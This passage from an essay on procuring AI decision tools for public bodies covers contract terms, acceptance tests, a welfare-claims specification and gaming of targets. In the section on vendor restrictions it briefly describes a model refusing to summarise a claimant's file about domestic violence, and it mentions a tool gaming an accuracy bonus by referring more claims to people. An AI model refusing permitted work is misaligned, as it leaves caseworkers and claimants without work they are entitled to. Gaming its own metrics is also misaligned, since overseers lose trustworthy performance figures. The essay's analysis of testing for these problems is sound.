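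The Defense Department's guidance of October 2026 has the clearest procedure for disputing an output, but it covers only outputs that seem to violate the Trump administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" for language models. The guidance puts those principles into model contract terms, which officials can tailor to the purchase. When the department notifies a vendor in writing of a possible violation, the vendor has 15 business days to respond, MeriTalk reports. The department treats compliance as a material term, so it has grounds to act if the vendor doesn't correct a violation.

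A similar procedure could work for an ordinary, recurring factual error. But the office of 30 caseworkers would decide 15,750 claims during the 15 business days it could take to get a reply, so the buyer would need to stop using the system for the affected kind of claim while it waited.

In the EU, a group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission has published voluntary model clauses for public buyers, which it updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the AI Act closely, so the vendor must design the system for effective human oversight. The vendor must also help the buyer explain to affected people how the system reached a result, which would help a claimant prepare an appeal. The clauses are meant as an annex to a larger contract and leave acceptance, payment and liability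 to that contract, so a buyer who wants an acceptance test has to add it there.

IEEE's procurement standard, IEEE 3119-2025, sets out a process instead of contract wording. It includes a separate evaluation of the proposed solution, which would be a natural stage for testing staff and system together, but its published scope doesn't list such a test. Hospitals have voluntary guidance, issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health organisations and technology companies. Its seven elements include quality monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events involving AI. The guidance encourages hospitals to check that a tool works for their own patients, but that doesn't test how their clinicians perform with it.

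| Terms or guidance | Knowing when to trust the system | Settling disagreements | Dealing with change | Requires a test of person and system together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Independent tests on data the vendor cannot see | User feedback suggested | Regular monitoring; return to old version encouraged | No |
| GSA clause | Reasonable efforts on accuracy; model must acknowledge uncertainty | Government can suspend use | Notice periods of 30 days, 7 days and 5 business days | No |
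| US defence guidance | Documentation on the model and its safeguards | Vendor replies to disputed outputs in 15 business days | Vendor must correct violations | No |
| EU model clauses, full version | Information and design for human oversight | Help with explaining individual results | Corrective action by the vendor | No |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Separate evaluation of vendor and solution | Left to the buyer | Left to the contract | Not in its published scope |
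| Joint Commission and CHAI | Local checks and staff training | Confidential reports of safety events | Continuing quality monitoring | No |

A buyer who wants a joint test therefore has to write it into the contract. Nothing in the American rules prevents this. M-25-22 encourages agencies to pay for outcomes, and the number of correct decisions caseworkers make with a system is an outcome.

### When the vendor restricts the buyer's use

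A vendor may also have requirements for the buyer. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the use of its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that mass surveillance using AI would threaten civil liberties. The department replied that it would act within the law, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

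The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Anthropic was selling to the government again by autumn, when MeriTalk (2026) reported that GSA had expanded its discount agreement for Claude.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. A vendor may know about weaknesses in its product that a buyer has not discovered, and may not want to supply it for a use where those weaknesses could kill someone. A buyer cannot plan its work around a vendor that may withdraw permission, and a government, unlike a vendor, answers to voters.

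GSA's March draft favoured the government by giving agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barring systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, though it did not require vendors to retrain their models. The June draft dropped the ban on refusals, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and retreated from the broad licence, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Summaries of the final clause by Mondaq and Legal 500 don't report that either provision returned. The final clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where they conflict, so a vendor that wants to restrict use is safest putting the restriction in the contract itself.

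GSA's general terms, set out in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), limit what a vendor can do after signing. The vendor can't suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. If it thinks an agency has broken the agreement, it must keep performing while it pursues the dispute under federal law. It also needs the agency's consent to change the terms in any way that alters the government's rights, raises prices or reduces the service.

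Private buyers and local councils don't get these protections automatically. Restrictions on use can affect ordinary work. A model might refuse to summarise a claimant's file because it describes violence at home. A vendor's policy might require a person to review every decision about benefits, so the system couldn't decide any claims alone. The buyer should have bidders list such restrictions in the tender, then test the system on some of its more distressing files to see whether it refuses them.

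### A specification for a welfare-claims tool

Suppose a benefits office with 30 caseworkers buys a tool that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. The caseworker reads the file, enters an answer, sees the recommendation and then decides. If the caseworker still disagrees with the tool, the claim goes to an arbiter. The office could build the following specification from the tests and procedures in the preceding sections. The thresholds are illustrative and come from the thousand-case example, not from a law or standard. Another office would need its own.

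| Stage | Requirement | Evidence | Illustrative threshold | Responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | Justify the tool against simpler changes; set the oversight policy | Signed report; staff's unaided accuracy on 400 old claims | Budget allows 12 minutes per claim | Buyer | No tender until the budget does |
| Tender | Tool can hide its output, state its confidence and log each step; vendor lists restrictions on use | Demonstration on 50 of the buyer's files | Every function works and the tool refuses no file | Vendor | Buyer rejects the bid |
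| Acceptance: tool alone | Tool is accurate on claims the vendor has not seen | 1,000 recent claims | At least 830 right | Vendor | One retest on new claims, then no purchase |
| Acceptance: staff and tool | Staff decide better with the tool and catch its errors | 1,440 readings by 24 caseworkers | Accuracy 4 points above staff alone; *s* of at least 0.5 | Both | New screen or training, one retest, then either party may withdraw |
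| Operation: trust | Staff keep catching errors | 100 planted errors a month | At least 50% caught, averaged over two months | Buyer | Fewer claims per day, retraining or a new screen |
| Operation: disagreements | Office records both answers and the reason; arbiter settles disputes | Monthly log | 95% settled within five working days | Buyer; vendor for the log | Existing payments continue; office adds arbiters |
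| Operation: results | Final decisions stay accurate | Random audit of 400 claims a month | No more than 17% wrong | Both | Larger audit; suspension if it confirms the problem and staff do better unaided |
| Updates | 30 days' notice and access to both versions | Both versions run on 1,000 confidential claims | New version keeps 98% of the old one's right answers | Vendor | Old version stays, or buyer leaves without penalty |
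| Exit | Buyer can export every record, including caseworkers' answers and reasons | Trial export each year | Buyer can read all of it without the vendor's software | Vendor | Buyer keeps the last 10% of the price |

The pass marks allow for chance. A tool with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would get at least 830 of 1,000 claims right about 96 per cent of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would do so about 1 per cent of the time. In the joint test, the reviewer who scored 865 is 6.5 percentage points better than the staff alone and would normally pass, but the one who scored 835 is only 3.5 points better and misses the mark for *s* by a wide margin.

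The specification does not require staff using the tool to outperform the tool alone, because a test of this size could not establish that. If the office would let the tool decide some claims by itself, it should also compare these two arrangements as far as the data allow.

These requirements would take about 1,940 hours of staff time, or roughly 4 per cent of the working time of 30 caseworkers. The 400 old claims and the 1,440 test claims each need one reading by a caseworker and another by someone who settles the right answer. At 12 minutes a reading, that comes to 736 hours. The monthly audits add 960 hours over a year and the planted errors add 240. Senior staff, who are paid more, would do some of this work. That seems reasonable for an office that decides more than 200,000 claims a year. An office that uses AI to sort its incoming post should ask for much less, perhaps only a demonstration,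 notice of changes and the right to leave.

### Enforcing the terms

Most of the remedies let the office withhold money, keep the old version or end the contract. They are easier to use than a claim for damages, because the office would struggle to prove that the vendor, rather than a hurried caseworker, caused a particular wrong refusal. But an office can't credibly threaten to leave if it no longer has staff who can do the work, so its bargaining position depends partly on keeping those skills.

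About half of the terms in the table bind the buyer, and a vendor has little reason to enforce them. It won't complain that caseworkers get only four minutes per claim as long as the office pays its bill. Claimants would care more, but they are not parties to the contract. The office should therefore publish the results of the joint test and the audits, or at least report them to an outside auditor or an elected body that can demand changes.

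### Gaming the targets

Once money or reputations depend on a target, someone may find an easier way to meet it than doing the work well. This makes an override quota a bad target, though an office might adopt one to show that its reviewers are independent. Suppose caseworkers must override 10 per cent of recommendations, and one of them picks 100 of 1,000 claims at random to override. If the tool is right on 85 per cent of claims, this corrects 15 wrong answers and spoils 85 right ones, so 780 answers are right instead of 850. Caseworkers could meet a ceiling on overrides just as easily, by following the tool whenever they neared the limit. The office should instead count right and wrong overrides.

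Easy test cases can also make a poor tool look good. A tool might be right on 90 per cent of typed claims and 30 per cent of handwritten ones. If one claim in five is handwritten, the tool is right on 78 per cent overall and should fail the acceptance test. If only one test claim in 20 is handwritten, it will score about 87 per cent and pass. This can happen without cheating, because typed claims are easier to collect. The buyer should have someone with no stake in the purchase draw the random sample and compare its mix with the office's normal work.

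Every retest also needs claims that the vendor has not seen. Under GSA's March draft, the government owned its test data and methods and did not have to disclose them. A vendor might reasonably object that it can't challenge a mistaken test without seeing it. The buyer could show the vendor a small sample of the disputed answers after the test and stop using those claims in later tests.

If the vendor earns a bonus for accuracy on the claims that its tool decides alone, it can also raise that figure by making the tool refer more claims to people. The contract would need to limit the share of claims referred or, better, reward the accuracy of all the office's decisions. Planted errors become less useful once staff learn to recognise them, so the office should change them every month.

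### Closed models

Most of the specification doesn't require vendors to open a proprietary model to inspection, which they often say they can't do. The buyer needs to run its own claims through the model, know which version produced each answer and receive notice before the version changes. It doesn't need the model's internal settings or training data. Where the vendor has real trade secrets, an independent tester bound by confidentiality can examine them.

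BSA raises a harder problem. A company that builds a claims tool on another firm's model may get little warning when that firm changes it. A small vendor that can't control the model can't really honour a guarantee, even if the buyer demands one. A better term would require the vendor to use a fixed version for as long as the model's supplier offers it, and to pass on the supplier's notices promptly. When the old version is withdrawn, the buyer can test its successor, return to manual work during the test, and leave without penalty if the successor fails. The buyer still bears some of the disruption, but avoids paying for a guarantee that the vendor can't honour.

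Some products give no usable confidence figure either. The vendor can then report how often the tool was right for each kind of claim in the buyer's own test. This is cruder than a figure for each claim, but caseworkers will at least know that the tool does badly on handwriting.

### The privacy of caseworkers

The specification creates a record of each caseworker's first answer, whether they changed it, their reason and perhaps how long they took. Managers could use this record to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Staff who suspected this would have good reason to agree with the tool, which would make the data less useful for its original purpose. In some countries, staff also have a legal say. German works councils, for example, have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

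The office can replace names with codes in the data it uses for testing, and have someone outside the line of management hold the key. Caseworkers would see their own results, managers would see results for the team, and the vendor would see neither names nor codes. The office should agree these limits with staff before the tool is put into use and set a date for deleting the data. It still has to keep the name of the person who decided each claim in the claimant's file, because an appeal may depend on what that person knew.

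The office loses little by this, since figures for one caseworker would be unreliable anyway. The rules should allow an exception for suspected misconduct, such as approving claims for relatives, but they should name who can authorise a search of the records and on what grounds.

### Buyers without testing staff

A small council or charity may have nobody who can design a test. If it shares a test with similar organisations, they can also share the contract wording and the panel that settles the right answers. M-25-22 provides for a shared repository of tools, standard clauses and negotiated prices, but only for federal executive agencies. Councils and charities could set up something similar through an association or purchasing group. They should be cautious about using results from an organisation whose staff are more experienced or whose claims are different.

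A small buyer can also learn from a very small test. It could divide 30 old claims, ten of them containing real errors by the tool, among five staff. At 12 minutes a claim, this takes six hours in total. If the staff miss all ten errors, their true catch rate is probably below 26 per cent, because with a higher rate they would miss all ten less than 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The buyer then knows that it can't rely on its staff to catch this tool's errors. If they catch seven, the result is encouraging but not very precise, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

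A small buyer could keep four terms in the contract: a trial period on its own cases, notice before the vendor changes the model, ownership of its records and the right to leave without penalty. These cost a vendor relatively little and should deter few bidders. If the buyer can't get even these terms, it can limit what it uses the tool for. For instance, a charity could let the tool suggest which grant applications to read first, but have people read all of them before rejecting any.
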